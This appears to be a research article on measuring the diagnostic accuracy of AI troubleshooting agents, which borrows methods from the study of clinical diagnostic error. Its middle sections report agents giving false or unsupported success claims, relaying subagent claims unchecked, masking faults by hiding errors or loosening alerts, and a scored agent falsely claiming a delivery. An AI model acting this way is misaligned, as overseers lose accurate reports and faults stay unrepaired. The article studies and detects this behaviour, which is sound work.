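A full diagnosis also explains how the fault produced the symptom. In a hypothetical online shop, the stock service leaks memory and stops responding. The cart then can't confirm that items are available, so checkout fails and triggers the alert. The propagation path is stock → cart → checkout.

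This path has three services, called nodes, and two directed links, called edges. Let *V*\* and *E*\* be the true sets of nodes and edges, and *V* and *E* the sets in the agent's answer. Then

node F1 = 2|*V* ∩ *V*\*| / (|*V*| + |*V*\*|)

edge F1 = 2|*E* ∩ *E*\*| / (|*E*| + |*E*\*|)

where ∩ means the items that both sets contain. Each score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. Missing items and extra items both lower it.

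| Agent's path | Root cause it names | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stock → cart → checkout | Stock (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| stock → checkout and cart → checkout | Stock (right) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| cart → checkout | Cart (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| checkout → cart → stock | Checkout (wrong) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The agent in the second row names the right cause but treats the cart as a separate problem, so an engineer might waste time repairing it. The agent in the third row blames the wrong service and still gets a higher edge F1. Path scores are therefore useful only alongside a check of the root cause. The last agent finds every service but gets the direction of the path backwards, which node F1 can't detect.

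Neither score covers what went wrong inside a service. An agent that wrongly blamed a network fault in the stock service could still get full marks on both. Riddell and colleagues checked only whether the predicted path exists on the map of the system, which is a looser test because a path can exist there even if the fault never travelled along it.

### Five thousand investigations

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used path scores to study 5,000 trajectories. Its 500 cases came from RCABench, a set of staged failures in a train-booking system. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that RCABench's developers injected 9,152 faults to get 1,430 validated failures, and warns that simpler benchmarks may overestimate how well diagnostic methods work.

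For each case, Lu and colleagues reconstructed the true propagation path from the injection records and the system's telemetry (its metrics, logs and traces). They ran nine agent frameworks (the software around a model that organises its investigation) on Qwen 3.5 Plus, and one of the nine, ThinkDepth.ai, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well. At the end of each run, the agent named a root-cause service and wrote out the propagation path.

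| Framework and model | Right service | Node F1 when right | Edge F1 when right | Edge F1 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Even when the agents named the right service, no configuration averaged more than 0.67 on edge F1. An agent would score 0.67 if it reported two of the three links in the true path plus one false link.

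Switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Sonnet raised accuracy by almost 11 points but hardly changed the path scores of correct runs. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the better model finds more causes without explaining them better. This may understate the improvement, because Sonnet kept a similar average while its correct runs included more hard cases. It did much better on long paths (97% against 66% when the fault was four links from the alert). Over all 500 cases, edge F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.64.

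The agents also wrote these paths from memory of the investigation and didn't have to verify each link, so a low score could reflect a careless summary of a good investigation.

Lu and colleagues analysed the steps of the four general-purpose frameworks, which all queried the same database of telemetry, and concentrated on ThinkDepth.ai. In successful runs, the agent kept returning to services on the true path and followed up on what its last query had shown. In failed runs, it more often moved to unrelated services or ran queries that returned nothing. In one failed run, it reached the faulty service at step 37 but never inspected that service's metrics. It then went back to the symptom and blamed a service that the fault had only affected.

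Sonnet acted on the previous result in 54% of rounds, compared with 25% for Qwen. It also measured the resources of a particular service, such as its memory or processor use, in 83% of its runs, compared with 17% for Qwen. These measurements probably helped, because Sonnet led by a wide margin on resource faults (94% against 75%) but not on faults in web requests (87% against 88%).

Claude Code's failed investigations ran longer than its successful ones, averaging 63 rounds compared with 51. Hard cases may take longer and fail more often, so this doesn't show that stopping sooner would help.

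Two of the researchers then coded all 154 of ThinkDepth.ai's failed runs by what had gone wrong with the evidence:

| Failure | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the link it claimed between two services | 68% | 54% |
| Never checked the relevant resource or restart records | 64% | 34% |
| Misread what a measurement meant, such as which service was calling which | 62% | 86% |
| Took the loudest anomaly for the cause | 33% | 42% |
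| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 35% | 28% |

A run could have several failures. The last row shows anchoring in its usual clinical sense, which was far from the most common problem. Qwen more often failed to collect evidence, while Sonnet more often collected it and misread it.

A list of failures from failed runs has the same weakness as Graber's 100 diagnostic errors, since the same habits may be common in successful runs. Lu and colleagues later dealt with this by coding 684 runs on another benchmark, including the successful ones. Incorrect runs had an average of 3.29 kinds of failure and correct runs 0.71. Hindsight could still have widened the gap, because the coding relied on knowing the true cause. (The same list of failures is the basis of DiagGuard, their set of added checks for agents.)

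### Right answers with little support

In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 500 failures with verified propagation paths. On average, the agents named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of cases, and connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. Lu and colleagues cite the first figure as "76.0% of agents", but it is a percentage of cases.

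If both percentages are shares of all cases, the agents identified a correct service without a verified path in 14.5% of cases. That is 19% (14.5/76.0) of the cases that would count as correct under the looser standard. They named the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases. So they usually found something relevant but missed another cause or added a false one, which matters to an engineer deciding what to repair.

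A path score is based on what the agent wrote at the end. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, instead checked which evidence the agent had opened. In their main example, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an earlier step used the previous day's exchange rates. The reference evidence is the rates, payments and revenue tables. Coverage is the share of these tables that the agent inspected, so an agent that names the right table after inspecting only one has a coverage of 1/3. Kwok and colleagues call any correct answer with coverage below 1/2 a lucky guess.

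Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, made 896 attempts and found the right cause in 431. Of those correct diagnoses, 75 (17%) were lucky guesses. That share ranged from 15% to 23% by model, so even the more accurate models made lucky guesses.

All 75 came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message. When a number was wrong but no error appeared, all 105 correct answers had adequate support. Agents could apparently get some answers from the error text alone. But a message that names the faulty column is evidence too, so some of these "guesses" were probably sound inferences. The method also accepts only one set of evidence per case, and in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent could take the shortest route to the cause and still fall below the threshold.

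*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored how agents worked in 1,136 code-repair runs that passed their tests. It classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", with problems such as blind retries or no verification. The label describes a messy process, which may well still produce a patch that removes the fault. Patches that only guard the crash site may also come from tidy runs.

### What a written explanation can show

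Suppose an agent reports that it blamed a memory leak because memory use rose by 200 MB an hour. Its trajectory can show whether it looked at the memory graph, but not whether it based its diagnosis on the graph, because it may already have settled on a leak when it read the word "memory" in the alert. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their coverage score, and cite earlier research finding that a model's stated reasoning often doesn't reflect what caused its answer.

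A tester can check whether the evidence an agent cites influenced its diagnosis by changing that evidence and seeing whether the diagnosis changes, as in Woodward's account of causes. For example, the tester could run the agent 20 times with the original records and 20 times with a copy in which the memory graph stays flat. Suppose the agent blames a memory leak in 18 of the original runs. If it still blames a leak in 17 runs with the copy, the graph had little influence, even if the agent cites it in its explanation. If the count falls to 3, the graph had a large influence.

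A small change wouldn't prove the explanation false, though. The agent might have had a second sufficient reason, such as a log entry about running out of memory, in which case the tester would have to alter both. The altered records also have to be consistent with each other, or the agent may notice the contradiction and investigate that instead.

Kwok and colleagues similarly varied the information agents received about the symptoms. Withholding the logs hardly affected accuracy as long as the agents still saw the precise error. When they also made the symptom description vague, both accuracy and lucky guesses fell. These results are better evidence that some answers depended on the error text than any explanation the agents could have written.

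An engineer about to make a repair needs an accurate explanation of the fault more than an accurate account of how the agent reached its diagnosis. The engineer can plot memory use and see the leak regardless of how the agent thought of it. The agent's actual reasoning matters more for predicting how it will handle the next fault, when the alert may not contain a helpful word.

### Comparing claims of success with the system

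*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a developer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code split its instructions into chunks and discarded all of them because each began with a comment.

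Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). One exaggerated detail was enough for a report to count, even if the work succeeded, so 37% isn't the share of repairs that failed. But in a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected when challenged, 69% overstated the task's success. Others misdescribed what the agent had observed or gave a faulty technical explanation.

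In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of the system in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents claimed success at the end of 616 (36%) of the 1,730 conversations that failed. The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check the result. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's checks may not explain the whole gap.

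Asking another model to read the conversation didn't reliably catch these claims. Advani measured how often a judge ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where 0.5 is chance. None of five judge models scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, partly because confident closing words swayed their rankings. Yang and colleagues had better results with GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. Their detector compares each claim in a report with the agent's records, and it scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was just asked to find unfaithful claims.

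A tester who has replayed the failure can check the agent's main claim without a judge. The agent can finish by choosing one of three statements: the fault is gone, the service is restored but the fault remains, or the problem is unresolved. The tester then compares that statement with the replay result and the diagnosis score.

| Diagnosis | Fault after the repair | Agent's statement | What probably happened |
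|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Gone | Gone | A repair based on the diagnosis |
| Wrong | Gone | Gone | A lucky repair, or a diagnosis the agent later corrected |
| Right | Remains | Remains | An honest mitigation |
| Right | Remains | Gone | A failed repair that the agent didn't check, or masking of a known fault |
| Wrong | Remains | Gone | Masking after a misdiagnosis |

This comparison can produce two different rates. In the earlier example, the agent cleared 150 alerts but left the fault in place in 30 cases. Suppose that in 12 of those 30, it now reports that the fault remains. It then claims 138 repairs, of which 18 are false, so an engineer who reads "the fault is gone" has a 13% chance of being misled. But the agent also gives a false report in 18 of the 30 cases where the fault remains, or 60%. An agent can lower the first rate by repairing more faults, even if it still gives false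 reports on the same share of the faults it leaves in place.

Advani's 36% is a rate of the second kind. If every successful conversation also ended with a claim of success, the rate of the first kind would be 616/(616 + 8,146), or 7%.

An agent may also pass on another agent's false claim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An SRE agent that hands the repair to a subagent therefore needs to check the system directly before reporting success.

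If developers also use the test for training, the score has to depend on the agent's statement as well as the final state. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), two agents tried to deliver audio clips before they had permission, and the system refused. One apologised for the error, while the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later got permission and completed the task, and both received full reward because the scoring program checked only the final state.

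## Finding masked faults in agents already deployed

When an agent closes an alert on a live service, often nobody knows the right diagnosis, as a tester who planted the fault would, and nobody replays the failure to see whether it returns. Evidence of a masked fault then has to come from later events or from someone who re-examines the case. Hospitals have the same problem with patients they treat and send home.

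### Autopsies

An autopsy lets doctors compare their diagnosis with what a pathologist finds in the body. Pathologists often grade disagreements on the Goldman scale, where a class I error is a major missed diagnosis whose detection could have changed the treatment and prolonged the patient's life. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* describes 1,800 Berlin autopsies in which class I errors fell from 25.8% of cases in 1988 to 10.7% in 2008.

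Those percentages apply only to patients who had an autopsy. According to *The autopsy is not dead*, US hospitals once autopsied 40 to 60% of patients who died and now autopsy under 5%. If doctors mostly request autopsies for deaths that puzzle them, errors will look more common than they are. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings*, a study of intensive-care patients, cites an estimate that autopsy rates of 30 to 40% or more give a fairly accurate picture in that setting. The study's autopsy rate was 53%, and about 10% of the autopsies revealed a missed diagnosis related to the death.

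The nearest equivalent in software is the review engineers hold after a major outage. It has a similar bias, because a leak that a weekly release keeps resetting may never cause an outage big enough to review. But engineers can also pick closed incidents at random and examine the running system, without waiting for a service to fail.

### Strokes after a visit for dizziness

SPADE (Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error) finds errors without re-examining individual patients. It pairs a common symptom with a dangerous disease that can cause it, then looks for a higher than expected rate of that disease soon after doctors sent patients home with a harmless explanation.

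The best-studied pair is dizziness and stroke. Dizziness often comes from a harmless problem in the inner ear, but a minor stroke can also cause it, and a major stroke may follow within days or weeks. Some dizzy patients would have had a stroke anyway, so the method has to subtract the usual rate. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dizzy Stroke ED Specs* sets out the calculation for an emergency department:

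excess = *S*₁ / *N*₁ − (*S*₂ / 9) / *N*₂

*N*₁ is the number of visits that ended with a diagnosis of benign dizziness, and *S*₁ is how many of these patients entered hospital with a stroke within 30 days. *S*₂ counts first strokes from day 91 to day 360. Dividing it by nine gives an average for 30 days, by which time the danger from a missed minor stroke should have passed. *N*₂ leaves out patients who had a stroke in the first 90 days. (The full version also adds tiny constants to cope with zero counts.)

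The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3614* gives results for 383,017 patients at 967 US emergency departments from 2015 to 2017. The average excess was 17.7 strokes per 10,000 discharges.

Comparing strokes with a second disease helps rule out the possibility that these patients were simply in poor health. In a separate set of 56,746 visits, Johns Hopkins found an early peak in strokes but not in heart attacks.

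The analysis can also work backwards from a bad outcome. In *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014) started with 187,188 stroke admissions and looked for emergency visits in the previous 30 days. Visits for dizziness were 2.4 times as common as expected and clustered in the last few days before the stroke. Visits for back or abdominal pain, which strokes rarely cause, were spread evenly over the month.

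SPADE counts harm, so it misses wrong diagnoses that caused no harm. It is also imprecise for a single hospital. A quarter of the 967 departments scored below −7. A negative score would mean that missing strokes prevented later ones, which is implausible, so chance must account for much of the variation. Only eight departments had a statistically significant excess. Reviewers for the National Quality Forum also questioned the assumption that strokes after day 90 are unrelated to the original misdiagnosis, and some feared that publishing the scores would lead hospitals to order unnecessary brain scans.

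### The same calculation for alerts

A company could apply the method to its SRE agent in five steps:

1. Pair an alert with a serious incident that the same fault could cause, such as a high-memory alert and a crash from lack of memory.
2. List the alerts that the agent closed as fixed, leaving out those where it said the fault remained. Count each service once per follow-up period, so that one leak with a daily alert doesn't fill the list.
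3. Count how many of these services had the paired incident soon afterwards, within the time a masked fault would probably take to return.
4. Count the same incidents in a later period and scale the number to the same length of time. This is the usual rate.
5. Subtract the usual rate, then repeat the calculation with an incident that the fault couldn't cause, such as an outage from an expired security certificate.

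Suppose that an agent closes 2,000 memory alerts as fixed. In the next two weeks, 50 of the services crash from lack of memory. From week 7 to week 18, 60 do, which is 10 per two weeks. Ignoring the small correction for services that have already crashed, the excess is

(50 − 10) / 2,000 = 2%

with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.7% if the crashes are independent. Certificate outages should show no such excess. If they do, something else is wrong with these services in the first two weeks, such as a run of careless releases.

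The 2% leaves out masked faults that didn't cause a crash within two weeks, so it isn't the same measure as the masking rate from staged tests. It may also include crashes caused by the agent's own change or by a traffic surge that had set off the alert. The calculation doesn't show which 40 of the 50 crashes were extra, so engineers would still have to investigate them.

The choice of periods matters as much as it does in medicine. A leak that causes a crash only when releases stop for a holiday might do so in week 10, which would raise the usual rate and make the agent look better. Teams could avoid some of this bias by plotting weekly crashes before choosing the two periods, then keeping the same periods for later comparisons.

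The crash count also has to come from records the agent can't change, such as failed customer requests measured from outside the system. It should include crashes in other teams' services, since a fault in one service can crash another. Johns Hopkins similarly counts stroke admissions to any hospital, not only the one that sent the patient home.

Small companies won't have enough data. At the same rates, a company with 100 alerts a year would expect two or three early crashes, compared with the usual average of 0.5, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

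### Comparing agents with people

Subtracting the usual rate doesn't make a comparison between agents and engineers fair, because they may receive different alerts. In this invented example, a fault returns more often after the agent's fixes for both kinds of alert, yet the agent has the better total:

| Alerts | Fault returned after the agent's fix | Fault returned after an engineer's fix |
|---|---|---|
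| Routine | 36 of 900 (4%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Difficult | 30 of 100 (30%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| All | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | 146 of 1,000 (14.6%) |

The agent looks better only because it received mostly routine alerts. If each had handled the combined mix of 60% routine and 40% difficult alerts, the agent's rate would be 14.4% and the engineers' rate would be 9.2%.

Someone has to grade the difficulty from the alert as it arrived, because an alert that led to a crash will look difficult in hindsight. Even then, the grades may miss differences between the alerts. *Stroke hospitalization after misdiagnosis of "benign dizziness" is lower in specialty care* (Chang, Bery and Wang, 2022) used SPADE to compare doctors and found more missed strokes in general care. Specialists may well be better at diagnosing dizziness, but their patients could also differ, for instance if another doctor has already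 ruled out a stroke.

A more reliable method is for a company to randomly assign alerts to the agent or an engineer, using only alerts that either could safely handle. The company should then count each outcome under the original assignment, even if the agent later hands the alert to an engineer. Otherwise, the agent could improve its record by handing over the difficult alerts.

### Simpler measures and how they mislead

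Most teams will start with measures that need less data. All of them can fail in both directions.

| Measure | Looks good although the fault remains | Looks bad although the repair was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | The agent raised a threshold | The team added new alerts |
| Same alert within 30 days | The fault takes longer to return, or sets off a different alert | A new fault sets off the same alert |
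| Reopened tickets | People open a new ticket instead | A customer reopens the ticket to ask something else |
| Repeated restarts | A scheduled job does the restarting and nobody counts it | Each new release restarts the service |
| Changes to alert rules and tests | The agent's code hides the error before any rule can detect it | The old rule was wrong |
| Expert review of a random sample | Reviewers rely on the agent's own report | Reviewers know about a later crash and read mistakes into the record |

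A drop in alerts or tickets is probably the most tempting measure and the hardest to interpret. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes an assistant for users of Tencent's data platform and measures its effect by the total number of tickets and the share of conversations that end in one. Both would fall if the assistant solved people's problems or if people gave up. A team running an SRE agent can compare alerts with failed customer requests. If alerts fall by half and the share of failed requests doesn't change, the agent has probably silenced alerts that mattered, or fixed only things that customers never noticed.

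Recurrence is more informative if the team can recognise the same fault when it returns. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that runs experiments on recommendation models and groups its failures by signature, such as the type of error and the recorded reason. After someone approves a change to the system's tools or instructions, the system checks later records for the same signature, and a match can reopen the investigation. An agent's patch could accidentally defeat this check by changing the error message.

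Teams often have evidence that a fault has recurred but don't use it. In an example from Microsoft's *Root Cause Analysis*, a page about its Azure SRE Agent, the agent traces a slow database to a missing index, recommends adding one, and notes that a similar fix went in three weeks earlier. As with the repeated restart in Microsoft's other example, the first fix may not have lasted.

To audit alert rules and tests, a team needs a record of every change and who made it. Changes an agent makes to a rule while its alert is still firing deserve attention first. A person has to judge each change, since some rules do need correcting. The team can also send each alert a harmless test signal every week to check that it still fires. Neither check would catch a patch like the guard in the shop example, because the patch doesn't change any rule.

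Expert review of a random sample can catch that kind of patch, and it shows how much the other measures miss. Hospitals use automatic triggers to pick out suspicious cases. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* gives the example of an unexpected return to the emergency department. But Mahajan, Singh and colleagues acknowledge in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* that triggers find only a narrow range of errors.

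Suppose an agent closes 1,000 incidents as fixed, and the same alert returns within 30 days in 100 of them. Reviewers examine all 100 and find 40 masked faults. They also examine a random 90 of the other 900 and find five, which suggests about 50 among the 900. Looking only at recurring alerts would then have missed more than half of the masked faults. The estimate of 50 rests on only five cases, so the true number could be anything from about 20 to 110. Reviewers should test the system itself wherever possible instead of relying on the agent's report.

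### Field data from 2025 and 2026

No independent study seems to have published how often faults return after SRE agents close incidents. The closest evidence comes from small studies and from coding agents.

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code through eight database incidents in ten days at a large technology company. Seven ended with a fix that held. In the eighth, a program ran out of memory because it loaded an entire customer list at once, and the team doubled the memory limit from 2 to 4 GB. The crashes stopped, but the program still loaded the whole list. The agent had identified the cause and the team postponed the full repair, so this was a mitigation rather than a masked fault.

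The agent often started with a wrong explanation before reaching the seven lasting fixes. It did so in all five incidents that depended on many operations running at once, and in one of these it proposed and discarded six causes before finding the right one. Pinto directed the agent and judged the results himself. Eight incidents are also too few to establish a failure rate. If the one unrepaired cause counted as a failure, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 2 to 47%.

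There is far more data on changes that coding agents make to open-source projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 accepted changes by five agents for 30 days. In 203 cases (4.5%), a later change fixed a problem with the agent's work. The odds of a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people in the same projects over the same period (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

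Comparing within projects removes one source of confounding, though agents and people may still have done different kinds of work. The 4.5% includes new features as well as repairs, and it counts a masked fault only if somebody noticed and fixed it within a month, so it isn't a recurrence rate. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest agents.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 changes in which agents had tried to make software faster, all of which had passed whatever review the project required. The researchers reran the code from before and after each change. Eighteen changes met their standard for delivering the improvement, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made things worse. The sample is small and includes only changes that also altered a test, but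 it shows that a later check can find many problems in accepted work.

Companies that run SRE agents mostly don't measure whether the agents mask faults. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes an agent that processed 10,492 incidents at Lenovo in 53 days. Its developers counted a diagnosis as correct if it named the right cause and component, as verified by a mitigation that engineers had confirmed. This check is more reliable than the agent's own report, but a mitigation can work even when the diagnosis is wrong.

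D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, studied 232 incidents at Amazon Web Services over 17 weeks. Their agent advised engineers, who made the repairs, and the main outcome was the time to resolve an incident. Datadog, which sells an SRE agent, also emphasises speed. Shan and Ratchford, in *How we built an AI SRE agent*, say that it shortens the time to resolution "by up to 95%", which is the company's own best-case figure. Restarting a leaking service is quicker than finding the leak, so an agent that masked more faults could score better on resolution time.

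## Clinical debiasing methods, tried on people and on models

Once a team can measure how often its agent masks faults, it can test ways to lower that rate. Several candidates come from medicine, where researchers have taught doctors about biases, made them ask "what else could this be?" and given them checklists. Most of these methods are easy to turn into a prompt. In controlled trials, some failed and others produced small gains.

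A debiasing method works for a troubleshooting agent only if it helps the agent repair more faults, as confirmed by replaying the failure. Reasoning that sounds more careful isn't enough. Most of the studies below scored answers or diagnoses, so they are indirect evidence about repairs.

### Teaching about bias

Hartigan and colleagues describe a course on cognitive biases that made medical residents better at recognising them, but its researchers didn't check whether the residents made fewer errors with patients. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of such teaching among students in general. Trained students did slightly better than untrained ones. Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was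 0.26, which means the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students. Every trial had a high or unclear risk of bias in its methods, and we don't know whether the benefit carries over to real decisions.

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested whether teaching medical students about cognitive biases would reduce their diagnostic errors. Eight groups of final-year students (145 people) attended a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias, where they practised catching both biases in themselves. The next three groups (46 people) had free study time instead. More than three weeks after the seminar, students diagnosed cases in a computer-based exam. One X-ray, for example, showed a broken bone in the hand and a dislocated fingertip.

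| Result | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there wasn't one | 64% | 77% |
| Found an uncommon disease that resembled a common one | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Both groups were at least as likely to report a second problem when none existed as when one did, so they don't seem to have known when a further search was worthwhile. The trial was too small to detect a difference much below 20 percentage points, and the researchers didn't assign students at random.

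The simplest equivalent for a model is a warning in the prompt. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) compares the warning "Be mindful of not being biased by cognitive bias" with other methods. Results from *CogBias* (2026) suggest that the effect of debiasing prompts depends on the bias. The prompts helped a great deal with response biases, including a 40.5% improvement on a measure of whether the order of the options affects the answer, but they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on biases of judgement.

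In one prompt, *CogBias* tells the model that similar past cases don't reliably predict the next one. That would be poor advice for an SRE agent when the last five outages all followed a bad release. Norman's objection about distracting clues applies here too.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes a doctor stop at a set point and question the diagnosis, whether or not anything seems wrong. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a version called SLOW, which stands for "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link", "Opposite" and "Worst case scenario". "Opposite" targets anchoring, and "Worst case scenario" targets search satisficing.

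Medical students and doctors diagnosed ten online cases, each written to trigger a bias. A computer randomly assigned them to work with or without a checklist called SLOW, which those in the SLOW group had to complete before they could move on. The SLOW group averaged 2.8 correct cases, compared with 3.1 for the control group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with SLOW to 0.45 more.

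O'Sullivan and Schofield had wanted 168 people in total, but about three quarters of the volunteers dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 37 in each group. The SLOW group also took only slightly longer, so some people may have clicked through the checklist without thinking.

In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors talked through the same cases aloud, most of them using SLOW. They liked the tool, and O'Sullivan and Schofield judged that it improved their thinking. Without the trial, SLOW would have looked like a success. A developer who adds a similar prompt to an agent and then reads a few trajectories could easily conclude, wrongly, that the prompt works.

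Neither trial was large enough to rule out a small benefit. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal and colleagues, 2022), the most recent meta-analysis of such tools, pooled 29 studies with 2,732 participants. The results varied widely until Staal and colleagues removed three studies that had first trained people with the tool. The remaining studies gave an effect size (*g*) of 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.29. The interval in the SLOW trial implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 cases, so a *g* of 0.20 would mean 0.3 more correct cases out of ten. Detecting an effect that small would normally take about 390 people in each group.

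Agents already use a form of cognitive forcing. *Adaptive Root Cause Localization for Microservice Systems with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2025) describes RCLAgent, which instructs its model to keep inspecting the system after naming a root cause, in case there is a deeper one. This can be slow and expensive. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left a later version of RCLAgent out of their comparison of diagnostic agents, *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, because each case cost about $0.90 and took up to an hour.

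An instruction to look deeper also makes sense only if there is something to find. The FaulT-Bench agents that kept probing healthy networks blamed harmless features, much as Sherbino's students reported injuries that weren't there.

### Telling a model when not to answer

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) reports the most direct test of a prompt against premature closure in models. The researchers took 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and AfriMed-QA, and removed the correct option from half of them. Models could choose an option or abstain. Choosing any option on a question with no correct one counted as premature closure.

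The baseline prompt instructed the model to respond as a careful clinician. The safety prompt also instructed it to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and included the statement that withholding judgement is always safer than guessing.

The researchers also used two sets of open-ended questions. One has 861 health conversations from HealthBench, some of which leave out information the model needs. The other has 191 queries that doctors wrote to push models into unsafe answers. In the safety prompt for these questions, the researchers told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if it lacked information. The table gives rates of premature closure without and with the safety prompt.

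| Questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% |
| AfriMed-QA | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% |
| HealthBench | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% |
| Adversarial queries | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% |

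On the multiple-choice questions, the average fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved the most, but partly by answering less often in general, since it also lost accuracy on the questions that still had a correct answer. Without Grok 3, the average fell from about 69% to 52%, and accuracy on those questions fell by only one percentage point.

The benefit of such a prompt depends on how many questions are unanswerable. For the four models other than Grok 3, it prevented about 17.6 wrong answers per 100 unanswerable questions but also removed about one right answer per 100 answerable ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, the prompt is worthwhile when more than about 5% of questions are unanswerable, and half of the test questions were.

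The prompt gave the models no new medical knowledge, so they must often have had some sign that no option was right and chosen one anyway. Hu and colleagues' distinction suggests that a prompt may restrain a model that answers despite low confidence but is unlikely to help one that is confidently wrong.

In the open-ended tests, models often responded to signs of danger but not to missing information. Without the safety prompt, they closed prematurely on 73 to 96% of the conversations that lacked context but seemed low-risk, compared with 5 to 36% of those that might be urgent. An SRE agent might similarly investigate a major outage carefully but restart a service without investigating after a vague, minor alert.

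One of the adversarial queries describes a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis, then asks for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 complied under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. In those cases, a better diagnosis wouldn't have helped, because the model had already identified the problem, like the agent that finds a leak and only restarts the service.

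Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also judged the open-ended answers. They agreed fairly well (κ = 0.685), but a label such as "answered without seeking clarification" depends partly on how a reply is worded. On HealthBench, premature closure fell by 4 to 8 points, while scores on the doctors' criteria generally rose by only 1 to 3 points.

### Structured reflection

In structured reflection, a doctor goes back over the findings of a case and reconsiders the diagnosis. Mamede and colleagues tested it on 36 residents in Rotterdam in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). The residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled the earlier ones but had a different cause, and the residents then diagnosed those four again using reflection.

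After reflecting on the four cases, second-year residents raised their average score from 1.55 to 2.03 out of 4, and first-year residents raised theirs from 2.03 to 2.31. Only the second-years had shown signs of availability bias, so reflection seems to have helped with other mistakes too. But looking at the cases a second time might have produced some of the gain, and the experiment had no comparison group that did only that.

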